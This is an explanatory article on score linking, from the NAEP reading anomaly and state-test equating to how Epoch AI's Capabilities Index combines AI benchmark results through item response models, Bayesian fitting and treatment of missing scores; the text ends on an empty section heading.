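A testing program's scores can stop being comparable over time even when it reuses its own questions. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to track changes in achievement. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that this was apparently the first such anomaly in NAEP's 18-year history. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not rule out that changes in how NAEP gave the test had lowered the scores.

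A government panel of 15 experts blamed those changes (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test, and had answered more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers was also much wider than in 1984, so the panel suspected that the changes had mainly hurt weaker readers. But one member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and pointed to a shift away from phonics in the early grades.

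NAEP investigated further during its 1988 assessment. The resulting report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), concluded that reading had declined only slightly by 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context (Rothman, 1990, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). The National Research Council's later account describes many very small effects, none big enough to explain the drop alone. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues advised: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP left the 1986 results out of its report on long-term trends.

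### Can fifty states share one scale?

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested linking the tests that states already used instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether this would work. In *Uncommon Measures* (1999), the Council's committee concluded that a single scale for all the state and commercial tests was not feasible. It also concluded that linking only a few of them would not help much unless they were very similar in content, format and use. The committee was equally doubtful about putting individual students' scores on the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

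Earlier attempts supported this view. The most ambitious was the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, which linked eight commercial reading tests under a $1 million contract, with about 5,000 students in each of 21 groups. The links were reasonably accurate, but the relationships between the tests differed among racial groups. Publishers had also changed their tests by the time the results came out, so the conversion tables were obsolete.

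Links to NAEP had larger problems. In North Carolina, 2,824 students answered questions from both the state test and NAEP. The link predicted statewide results well, but researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Another study of four states found that the link to NAEP differed between states by 0.18 to 0.6 standard deviations. In a third study, the 95% confidence interval for a student's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide, which is too wide to be useful for judging individual students.

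Links also went out of date when only one of the tests had consequences. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, as teaching moved closer to what the state tests covered. An old conversion would then have predicted NAEP scores that were too high.

### A better result for school districts

Averages are easier to link than individual scores, because students' good and bad luck mostly cancels out. Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2016) relied on this to compare average achievement across American school districts, even though each state had its own test. NAEP tests a sample of students in every state, so the mean and spread of each state's scores are known on the NAEP scale. Reardon and colleagues used linear equating to match the distribution of scores on each state's test to the state's NAEP distribution, with a correction for unreliability. If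 a state has a NAEP mean of 240 and a standard deviation of 30, for example, a district half a standard deviation above the state average on the state test would get an estimate of about 255.

Some districts had NAEP scores of their own, so Reardon and colleagues could check their estimates. The typical error for a single year or grade was about 0.1 standard deviations, or 3 points in the example. After averaging over years and grades, the estimates correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 with actual NAEP scores. The correlation with a separate commercial test, taken in several thousand districts, was 0.93. Reardon and colleagues concluded that the link was good enough for research on national patterns but not for ranking similar districts in different states.

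Critics doubted some of this. Averaging removes luck but not a bias that affects all of a district's students, such as a curriculum that suits the state test better than NAEP. Moses and Dorans (2021), in *Aggregate-Level Test-Scale Linking*, objected that the method pieces together tests of different constructs. They also showed that the conversion between two tests can differ from state to state even when district averages correlate at 0.98 or more. A constant shift doesn't change a correlation. If every district in one state scored 5 points higher on test Y than similar districts elsewhere, the correlation within each state would stay the same, but the conversion would be wrong by 5 points. Davison (2021), in *Commentary on “Validation Methods for Aggregate-Level Test Scale Linking”*, added that the evidence might support the method only over a limited range of achievement.

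### From students to AI models

AI benchmarks rarely share questions that could serve as an anchor, so an index builder usually has to link them through models tested on both. This is a single-group design, which suits AI models better than people because models don't get tired and an evaluator can stop them from remembering the first test.

The groups are tiny, however. GSM8K and the mock mathematics competition share only five models. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a simulation by Cambridge researchers, compared equating methods for groups of 50 to 2,000 candidates and found that the best method depended partly on group size.

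The four invented models from the first section show what happens when linear equating has too little to work with. Models A and B took both Easy and Middle. They average 0.66 on Easy and 0.25 on Middle, and the gap between them is 0.32 on Easy and 0.26 on Middle. Model C scored 0.73 on Middle, so its equivalent score on Easy is

0.66 + (0.32/0.26)(0.73 − 0.25) = 1.25.

No model can score 1.25, and C's true score on Easy is 0.95. Equipercentile equating can't help, because C scored higher on Middle than either model that took Easy. The link from Middle to Hard is even worse, because only C took both and one model isn't enough to determine a line. To link these tests, an index builder has to assume a link function, such as the logistic curve.

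Most of the conditions for equating also fail. GSM8K and FrontierMath arguably both measure mathematics, but a coding benchmark and a common-sense benchmark measure different things. A high correlation between them is weak evidence that they measure the same ability, because newer models do better on almost everything. Reliability differs because some benchmarks have thousands of questions and others only a few dozen. Equity fails because a developer with a strong coding model would much rather have it judged on code. The builder can guarantee only symmetry, by choosing a symmetric method. Even a link between mathematics benchmarks is therefore at best a calibration, and links across subjects are weaker.

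The NAEP anomaly shows that a change in the context of questions can disturb the scores of a national survey. Similarly, an evaluator who runs old and new models with different prompts or time limits may mistake the effect of those differences for progress. As with a revised benchmark, the remedy is to run some models under both sets of conditions.

Population invariance is the hardest condition to satisfy, because AI models are not a random sample from any fixed population. Developers decide which models to release, and evaluators decide which of those to test. Many are versions of the same model or learned from similar data, so ten of them may provide much less information than ten unrelated models. The usual standard errors for equating are derived for randomly drawn test-takers, so they would understate the uncertainty of a link between benchmarks. Developers also train newer models for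 skills that popular benchmarks test, much as teachers in Kentucky adapted to the state test. A conversion based on models from 2024 may therefore be wrong for models from 2026.

An index builder can test for this by calculating the link separately for different groups of models, such as those from different developers or years, and comparing the conversions. Five shared models are too few to divide into such groups.

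## How does a latent-variable model link benchmarks?

A latent-variable model turns each score into a distance between an AI model and a benchmark, and then combines the distances. For the four invented models, a reader can do this by hand. If every benchmark has a slope of 1, the logit of a score equals the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The seven visible scores have these logits:

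| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | −2.0 | – |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | – |
| C | – | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| D | – | – | 0.5 |

C's logit on Middle is 1.5 higher than B's. Middle's difficulty lowers both logits by the same amount, so C must be 1.5 more capable than B. D's logit on Hard is 1.5 higher than C's, so D is 3 above B, although B and D share no benchmark. Easy and Middle both put B 1.5 above A, which is one small consistency check.

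If A's capability is set at 0, then B's is 1.5, C's is 3 and D's is 4.5, and the difficulties are 0 for Easy, 2 for Middle and 4 for Hard. We can use these values to predict the five missing scores. For example, the prediction for C on Easy is σ(3 − 0) = 0.95, where linear equating gave an impossible 1.25, and the prediction for D on Middle is σ(4.5 − 2) = 0.92. All five predictions match the true scores, but only because the invented scores follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1, which real scores do only roughly.

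Real slopes are also unknown, and a gap in capability equals the gap in logits divided by the slope. D would be 3 above C if Hard had a slope of 0.5, but only 0.75 above C if the slope were 2. The seven scores aren't enough to determine the slope, because D has a score only on Hard. If an evaluator also ran D on Middle, the index builder could estimate D's capability from that score and then work out the slope of Hard.

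### From single questions to whole benchmarks

The general formula is

expected score = σ(a × (c − d)),

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. It comes from item response theory, where it gives the probability that a student answers one question correctly. Testers call the slope the question's "discrimination".

Ho and colleagues applied the formula to a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its answer to a single question. A model's answers to the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU, for example, become one number. Evaluators often publish only the averages, so using them let Ho and colleagues include more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier attempts to apply item response theory to language models.

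The slope means something different for a whole benchmark than for a single question, because it also depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Suppose every question has a slope of 1. If all the questions have a difficulty of 0, a model with a capability of 1 has an expected score of 0.73. If half have a difficulty of −3 and half a difficulty of 3, its expected score is only 0.55, because it gets nearly all of the first half right and few of the second. Scores on the mixed benchmark rise more slowly with capability, so its slope is shallower.

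Using averages also makes the results depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much, without adding any new data. They suggest fitting the formula to individual questions once enough results are available.

With positive slopes, the formula gives the more capable of two models a higher expected score on every benchmark, so a weaker model's lead in its own specialty counts as noise. (Versions with several capabilities per model relax this.)

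### Fitting 1,324 scores

With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had to estimate 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. They used least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between actual and expected scores. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the fit stops improving. This usually takes a few seconds.

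They also used regularization, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the estimated numbers. Without it, some estimates could grow without limit. For example, if a model had a perfect score on every benchmark it took, raising its estimated capability would always improve the fit slightly, because the logistic curve approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The calculation by hand used logits, but least squares compares the scores themselves, which gives less weight to scores near 0 or 1. Suppose the fit put D at 5.5 instead of 4.5. D's expected score would rise from 0.62 to 0.82 on Hard, but only from 0.989 to 0.996 on Easy. The squared error on Hard is about 800 times larger, so D's position depends almost entirely on Hard. This is sensible, since one mistake in a hundred questions could easily be luck. But a model therefore needs some scores in the middle range before its capability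 is well determined.

### Where the scale gets its zero and its units

Many different sets of numbers fit the scores equally well, which statisticians call an identifiability problem. Ho and colleagues describe two forms of it.

Shifting the scale by adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them the same, so the expected scores don't change. Changing the scale's units can also leave the scores the same. If every capability and difficulty in the four-model example were half as large and every slope were 2 instead of 1, the formula would give the same scores. Multiplying every capability, difficulty and slope by −1 also keeps the scores the same, but turns the scale upside down.

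Ho and colleagues remove this freedom by setting the slope of WinoGrande, the common-sense test, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, in its high setting, 2.65. These values give expected scores of 0.83 and 0.93 on WinoGrande.

Without the penalty, using another benchmark as the reference would change only the zero point and the units. Because the penalty depends on the size of the numbers, the choice of reference can also affect the results. Ho and colleagues tried other reference benchmarks and found the changes were usually very small.

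A reference benchmark can't put all the models on one scale if the score matrix splits into unconnected groups. If nobody had run C on Middle, no model would connect Hard to the other two benchmarks. An index builder could then move C, D and Hard up or down together without changing any expected score. The fit would still produce a number for every model, but the distance between B and D would depend only on the penalty and the starting values. Ho and colleagues' rule that each model needs at least four scores makes such splits less likely. When they relaxed it, most capabilities changed little, but more models had implausibly high or low values.

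### How well the formula fits

One way to check the fit is to compare the scores that the formula predicts with the actual scores. R² measures the share of the variance in the scores that the predictions account for. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, and for those with more than 40 it was 0.81. Over the whole dataset Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.0098, which means that predictions typically missed by about 0.10. (A straight line cut off at 0 and 1 fits about as well as the logistic curve.)

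The figures for individual benchmarks come from scores that were also used to estimate the capabilities, so they are a weaker test than predicting new results. They also leave out benchmarks with few scores, where estimates are least certain. A high R², like a high correlation between benchmarks, partly reflects general improvement across model generations, so it is weaker evidence about the order of models with similar capabilities. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gap of 0.2 changes the expected score by at most 0.05, half the typical error.

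Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers emphasize different skills.

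The rankings also broadly match what users of the models would expect. For instance, GPT-5 ranks above o3, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath ranks as more difficult than a test of visual physics. This check would reveal a very poor fit, but it is not independent evidence, because people form their opinions of models partly from benchmark results.

Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the newest benchmarks. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 0.05 on a new benchmark, and weaker models score about 0. The benchmark's difficulty is 5.4 if its slope is 1, but 3.5 if its slope is 3. Until some model scores well, it is hard to tell from the data which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason.

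### Why Epoch AI changed the method

Least squares gives each model one best value, but no natural measure of how wrong that value might be. Ho and colleagues drew error bars by moving one value until the quantity the fit minimizes had risen by 5%. The bars show which values are loosely determined, but because the 5% threshold is arbitrary, they don't have a stated probability of containing the true value.

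Later, Epoch AI used the bootstrap, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data to measure how much the results vary. An analysis with data from September 1, 2026 used 500 resamples. Some of the intervals were lopsided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, had an index value of 143.8 and a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. One likely cause is that a few scores strongly influenced the result, so resamples without them gave a very different value.

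In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) attributes the switch to better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report to November 4 and credits it to Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. Barry had built a Bayesian version of the index before Epoch AI adopted one, and outside researchers were already extending it in August.

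The new method keeps the same formula for the expected score, but it finds a probability distribution over all plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of a single best set. This requires further assumptions about how actual scores scatter around expected ones (the likelihood) and which values are plausible before anyone looks at the scores (the prior).

### How scores scatter

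Least squares gives an error of 0.09 the same weight at every score level, but scores usually vary less near the ends of the range. A model with an expected score of 0.50 may easily score 0.59, whereas a model with an expected score of 0.99 can't score much higher and should rarely score as low as 0.90.

The ECI now represents this with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own noise level n, which is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 0.50. For any other expected score μ, the standard deviation is

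2n × √(μ(1 − μ)).

If n is 0.10, the standard deviation falls to 0.06 at an expected score of 0.90 and to 0.02 at 0.99. The two numbers that define the beta distribution are μk and (1 − μ)k, where

k = (1 − 4n²)/(4n²).

For n = 0.10, k is 24, so an expected score of 0.50 gives a Beta(12, 12) distribution, a symmetrical hump centered on 0.50. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so scores on an erratic benchmark have less influence than scores on a consistent one, whereas least squares gave them equal weight.

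The beta distribution creates a new problem with perfect scores, because its formula uses the logit of the score, and the logit of 1 is infinite. Epoch AI therefore replaces scores above 0.999 with 0.999 and scores below 0.001 with 0.001. The choice of cutoff affects the capability estimates, because the only term in the log-likelihood that connects a score s to its expected value μ is k × μ × logit(s). A perfect score has a logit of 6.9 when it is replaced with 0.999, but would have a logit of 4.6 with a cutoff of 0.99 and 9.2 with a cutoff of 0.9999. With a higher cutoff, a perfect score raises the model's estimated capability more, even though the model's answers are the same. Tim H (2026) raised this issue in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, 13 days after Epoch AI announced the change.

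### Priors and constraints

The current ECI uses these priors, on a raw scale that Epoch AI later converts to index points:

| Quantity | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty | Uniform from −50 to 50 | All difficulties add up to 0 |
| Slope | Lognormal, centered on 1 | All slopes multiply to 1 |
| Noise level | Lognormal, typically around 0.10 | Between 0 and 0.5 |

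The two constraints on difficulties and slopes solve the identifiability problems. Requiring the difficulties to add up to 0 prevents the whole scale from shifting, and requiring the slopes to multiply to 1 prevents it from stretching. This spreads the role that WinoGrande played in the earlier method over all the benchmarks. The slopes are lognormal and therefore always positive, so the scale can't reverse. The noise level has an upper limit because no quantity between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5.

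The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical, so the fit also estimates how much slopes and noise levels vary across benchmarks. A benchmark with only a few scores therefore gets a slope close to the typical one unless its scores clearly indicate otherwise, while the slope of a benchmark with a hundred scores depends almost entirely on its own data. In the four-model example, Hard would get a slope near 1 for lack of better information, with wide uncertainty.

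Capability has no such typical value. The flat prior treats 40 as just as plausible as 2, so a model with only near-perfect scores could have almost any high value. To guard against this, Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if it has at least four normalized scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 and 1.

### Four thousand plausible answers

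The distribution covers hundreds of numbers, too many for it to be calculated directly, so a computer draws a sample from it. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, and sets that fit the scores and priors well are drawn more often. Epoch AI runs four separate chains of 1,000 draws each, using a standard method, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS).

Capabilities, difficulties and slopes are strongly correlated in these draws. For instance, if a draw has a higher difficulty for some benchmark, the models tested on it usually have higher capabilities too. These correlations slow down the sampler, so Epoch AI first runs a short pilot to measure them, and the main run uses the measurements to move through the plausible sets more efficiently. Without the pilot, the sampler would need about 12,000 draws per chain, but the results would be the same.

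Epoch AI accepts a fit only if the four chains agree closely, the sampler reports no numerical failures, and the draws contain as much information about each number as at least 400 independent draws would. If a fit fails any of these checks, the computer repeats it with more draws.

A model's published ECI is its average over the draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws, so if the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90% chance of being inside. If one model is ahead of another in 3,600 of the 4,000 draws, it has a 90% probability of being more capable. This probability can't be calculated from the two intervals alone, because when the estimated difficulty of a shared benchmark changes from draw to draw, both models' scores move together.

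The intervals do not account for the possibility that the statistical model is wrong. The model assumes that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated, so entering one benchmark twice under two names would shrink the intervals even though the second set of scores adds no new evidence. Including two coding benchmarks with similar questions has the same effect to a lesser degree.

### Two anchor models

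Raw capabilities have inconvenient values, so Epoch AI converts every draw to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. If c is a model's raw capability, and S and G are the raw capabilities of the two anchors, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − S)/(G − S).

Ho and colleagues estimate 1.81 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. With these values, the formula gives o3 a score of 146.7, close to the 147.1 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

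Neither anchor has an interval because the conversion fixes both in every draw, but their capabilities are still uncertain. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the two anchors, and intervals tend to be wider for models far from both. In the September table, which used the bootstrap but had the same anchors, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (at 149.6), 9.3 points for GPT-4 (at 126.2) and 17.8 points for LLaMA-7B, a small model (at 96.0). Older models also have fewer scores on the newer benchmarks, which probably explains part of the difference.

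### What the slope does

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both, but a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
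| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. Scores of 0.80 and 0.20 have logits of 1.39 and −1.39, so the distance between them is 2.77 divided by the slope. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that pace, the best models would take about a year to go from 0.20 to 0.80 on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

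The slope also determines much of a benchmark's influence on the index. Near a score of 0.50, one more ECI point raises the expected score by a quarter of the slope, which is 0.02 on WeirdML and about 0.05 on ARC-AGI. If both benchmarks had a noise level of 0.10, a single WeirdML score would locate a model to within about 5 ECI points, and a single ARC-AGI score to within about 2. The weight of a measurement grows with the square of its precision, so for models with an ECI near 145, the ARC-AGI score would count almost seven times as much as the WeirdML score.

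Epoch AI says that the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. Nobody chooses these weights, so nobody can adjust them to favor a particular developer. But a benchmark gets more weight when its results match those of the other benchmarks and separate models sharply, whether or not the skill it tests is important. If scores on a valuable but unusual skill had little to do with general capability, a benchmark of that skill would tend to get a shallow slope and a high noise level, and so would have little influence.

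### Why old scores change

The fit uses all the scores at once, so a new result can change the index value of a model that has not been retested. Suppose an evaluator runs D on Middle and it scores 0.88 instead of the 0.92 that the first fit predicted. The new score has a logit of 2.0, which puts D 2.0 above the difficulty of Middle, while the older scores, through C and Hard, put it 2.5 above.

If the slopes stay at 1 and the builder fits the logits by least squares, the disagreement of 0.5 spreads evenly over four scores: those of C and D on Middle and Hard. D falls from 4.5 to 4.125, and the difficulty of Hard falls from 4 to 3.75. C falls from 3 to 2.875, although its scores have not changed. A and B do not move, because their scores are not part of the disagreement.

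In Ho and colleagues' results, adding scores from before GPT-4 and GPT-5 existed changed the capability estimates for both models. Their main analysis leaves out the sparse data from before 2023. When they added back about 100 of these scores, GPT-5 went from 2.65 to 2.61, o3 from 2.51 to 2.48 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by about 6%.

Fixing two anchors prevents the whole scale from drifting, but any change in an anchor's raw capability shifts other models' scores. Suppose new results raised GPT-5's raw capability from 2.65 to 2.69. GPT-5's ECI would stay at 150, but o3's would fall from 146.7 to 145.9 even if its raw capability hadn't changed.

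A model's published ECI can change between editions of the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, gives o1 an ECI of 142.3, while the September 2026 table gives it 142.7. New scores for o1 could explain part of that change, but Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed. Comparisons between models should therefore use values from the same edition, especially if the alternative is to mix editions from before and after the switch to the Bayesian method.

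### Principal components

Before Ho and colleagues, some researchers summarized benchmark scores with principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used PCA and, according to Ho and colleagues, found that a handful of components explain much of the variation in benchmark scores.

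The first component in principal component analysis (PCA) is a weighted sum of a model's scores, with weights chosen to make the models differ as much as possible. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. For the complete table of the four invented models, including the five scores that nobody measured, the first component has weights of 0.43 for Easy, 0.73 for Middle and 0.53 for Hard, and accounts for 94% of the variance. On this component, the steps from A to B, B to C and C to D are 0.36, 0.41 and 0.34, which is close to the equal steps in capability.

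Basic PCA needs a complete table, so with only the seven visible scores, the builder would first have to fill in the other five. PCA also has no difficulty parameter and no S-curve. A fifth model, 1.5 above D, would score about 1.00, 0.98 and 0.88 on the three benchmarks. With the same weights, the first component would rise by only 0.19, about half as much as for the earlier steps, because scores on two of the three benchmarks would be close to the maximum. The logistic formula would still place the new model 1.5 above D. PCA's advantage is that it gives several numbers per model without extra effort, so it can show that one model is stronger at coding and another at mathematics.

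Ruan and colleagues also wanted to predict performance from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They found that, within certain model families, the components rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues' method and the ECI do not assume any such relationship. Both use only benchmark scores, so researchers can use the results to test whether capability rises steadily with release date or compute.

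## What if scores are missing or come from different sources?

If an index builder averages whatever scores each model has, a weaker model can come out ahead of a stronger one. In the four-model example, B has 0.82 on Easy and 0.38 on Middle, an average of 0.60. C has 0.73 on Middle and 0.27 on Hard, an average of 0.50. C's average is lower only because it took harder tests, and it scored almost twice as high as B on Middle, the only benchmark both took. With their true scores on every benchmark, C would average 0.65 and B 0.43.

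Such reversals could easily occur with real data, since about four fifths of the cells in Ho and colleagues' score matrix are empty.

### Why scores are missing

Statisticians classify missing scores by why they are missing. Scores are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with any score, as when a server fails. They are, confusingly, "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on scores that are in the table, as when an evaluator skips Hard for every model that scored below 0.50 on Middle. Scores are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing score itself, even after allowing for the visible ones. This happens when a developer withholds a benchmark result because it was poor.

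AI benchmark scores are generally not missing at random. Evaluators rarely run weak models on hard tests, where they expect scores near 0, or strong models on easy tests, where they expect scores near 1. If the observed scores fully explain these choices, a latent-variable model can account for them, because a strong AI model's other scores show that it is strong.

Withheld results are a worse problem, because the table doesn't show how poor they were. Suppose scores scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a developer publishes only those above expectation. The published scores will be about 0.08 too high on average. For a model whose capability is near WeirdML's difficulty, an error of that size on WeirdML corresponds to about 4 ECI points. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, it corresponds to about 1.5.

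### Complete tables and filled-in tables

The simplest remedy is to keep only models that have every score, but none of the four invented models has them all. This approach can also discard many models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. The largest complete table with four benchmarks had 42 models. With seven benchmarks it had 11, and with 13 it had six. The remaining models are also unusual, since popular models get the most tests.

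A builder can instead estimate the missing scores, which is called imputation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this with low-rank matrix completion, which assumes that a few numbers per model and per benchmark are enough to reproduce the whole table. Their method, BenchPress, takes the logit of each percentage score and converts each benchmark's results to z-scores. It then predicts a model's value on a benchmark as

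overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The model's offset is the average of its visible values minus the overall mean, and the benchmark's offset is calculated the same way. The numbers u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ belong to the benchmark. The computer holds one set fixed while solving for the other, then swaps them and repeats. Finally, it converts the predictions back into scores.

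When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 percentage points. In a harder test with 27 models, they predicted each new model's scores using only data from earlier models and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that improvement is automatic, because they counted the known scores as predictions with no error.

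The predictions usually put two models in the right order on a benchmark. They did so for 84% of pairs whose true scores differed, and for 92% when the gap was at least five points.

Researchers can only run such tests by hiding scores that exist. The empty cells are mostly pairings that nobody thought worth running, such as an old model on a new test, and predictions for them could be much worse. GPT-5.5 may also have done better on hidden scores than it would on missing ones, because it could remember some published results. Given the scores of five similar models, it predicted hidden scores with a median error of 3.5 points when it saw the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it did not. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests its general-purpose method, MatrixFormer, on the BenchPress data, and also has to leave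 out the cells that were already empty.

Imputation doesn't automatically fix the order of B and C either. If a builder converts the seven visible logits to z-scores and averages them for each model, B gets 0.50 and C gets only 0.11, because the only other score on Hard is D's, which is higher than C's. In BenchPress, the terms with u and v have to correct for this, and they need far more data than the example contains. A builder who averages a filled-in table should also include the uncertainty of the estimates in the index, since treating them as real scores would make the index look more precise than it is.

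### Ranking models with gaps

Rank-based rules need a way to place models that were not tested on a benchmark. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. On Easy, B beat A, and D was not tested. D could come first, second or third among the three. B is above D in two of these three rankings, so B gets two thirds of a win over D. If neither model in a pair was tested, each gets half a win. Adding up a model's wins over all benchmarks gives its Borda count.

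Himmi and colleagues say that the common practice of discarding incomplete data causes bias, and their method uses every visible result. But it treats every position for an untested model as equally likely. In the example, it gives B 5.33 wins, level with D and ahead of C, because it doesn't account for why D was not tested on Easy, which is that D was too good for it.

*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) ranks AI models on individual test questions and combines the rankings with a Plackett-Luce model. This assigns each AI model a strength, and the chance that one ranks above another depends on the difference between their strengths, through the same logistic curve as before. The ranking for each question leaves out models that were not tested on it. In the example, the method gets the order right because C beat B and D beat C. It can't estimate the size of the gaps, because no weaker model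 ever beats a stronger one in the example, but results on thousands of separate questions would include such upsets.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of visible scores | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Borda count over possible rankings | 2.42 | 5.33 | 4.92 | 5.33 |
| Latent capability | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Average of all true scores | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The invented scores suit the latent-variable model, but its success still shows why most builders of long series prefer it. It accounts for the difficulty of the tests each AI model took, so an AI model isn't rated as weak just because its tests were hard.

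### How many scores are enough?

Most builders leave out models with too few scores. The minimum is a compromise between covering more models and having a fuller table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and only 7.6% of the cells had scores. They merged near-duplicates and then tried several minimums:

| Scores per model | Scores per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Cells with scores |
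|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 23% |
| 15 | 12 | 61 | 81 | 37% |
| 20 | 12 | 41 | 69 | 48% |

They chose the mildest of these three but say other choices are equally reasonable. The computer has to apply the rule repeatedly because removing a model can push a benchmark below its own minimum.

The current ECI requires at least four scores for each model and counts only those between 0.1 and 0.9 towards that minimum. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index to illustrate why scores near the extremes are less informative. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score of 50% puts a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while 95% puts it at 176 ± 4. The rule may therefore delay the inclusion of a very strong new model until evaluators have run it on enough hard benchmarks. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for its single-domain indices, such as mathematics, so those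 values rest on less evidence.

A minimum per model does not guarantee strong links between benchmarks. In the example, only C connects Middle to Hard. If C had scored 0.17 on Hard instead of 0.27, D would be 2.1 above C instead of 1.5, and with a score of 0.37 it would be only 1.0 above. A single score would thus move D, and every later model that took only Hard, relative to A and B. If 25 unrelated models had taken both benchmarks, the typical error of the link would be a fifth as large. (Anthropic's version of the ECI has so few links between internal and public benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.)

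*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model from a table with scores in 6% of its cells, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs initially settled on different answers that fitted the scores about equally well. The runs agreed on what the four abilities were only after the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

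Estimating four abilities takes more data than estimating the ECI's single number, so this result does not mean the ECI is equally unstable. But the second assumption would be awkward in any index meant to measure progress, because it assumes some of that progress in advance. The same data also have a gap that no statistical method can fill, because nobody had run eight older question-answering benchmarks on any model released after mid-2024. The newest models' ability on those benchmarks is therefore a guess.

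### One model, many scores

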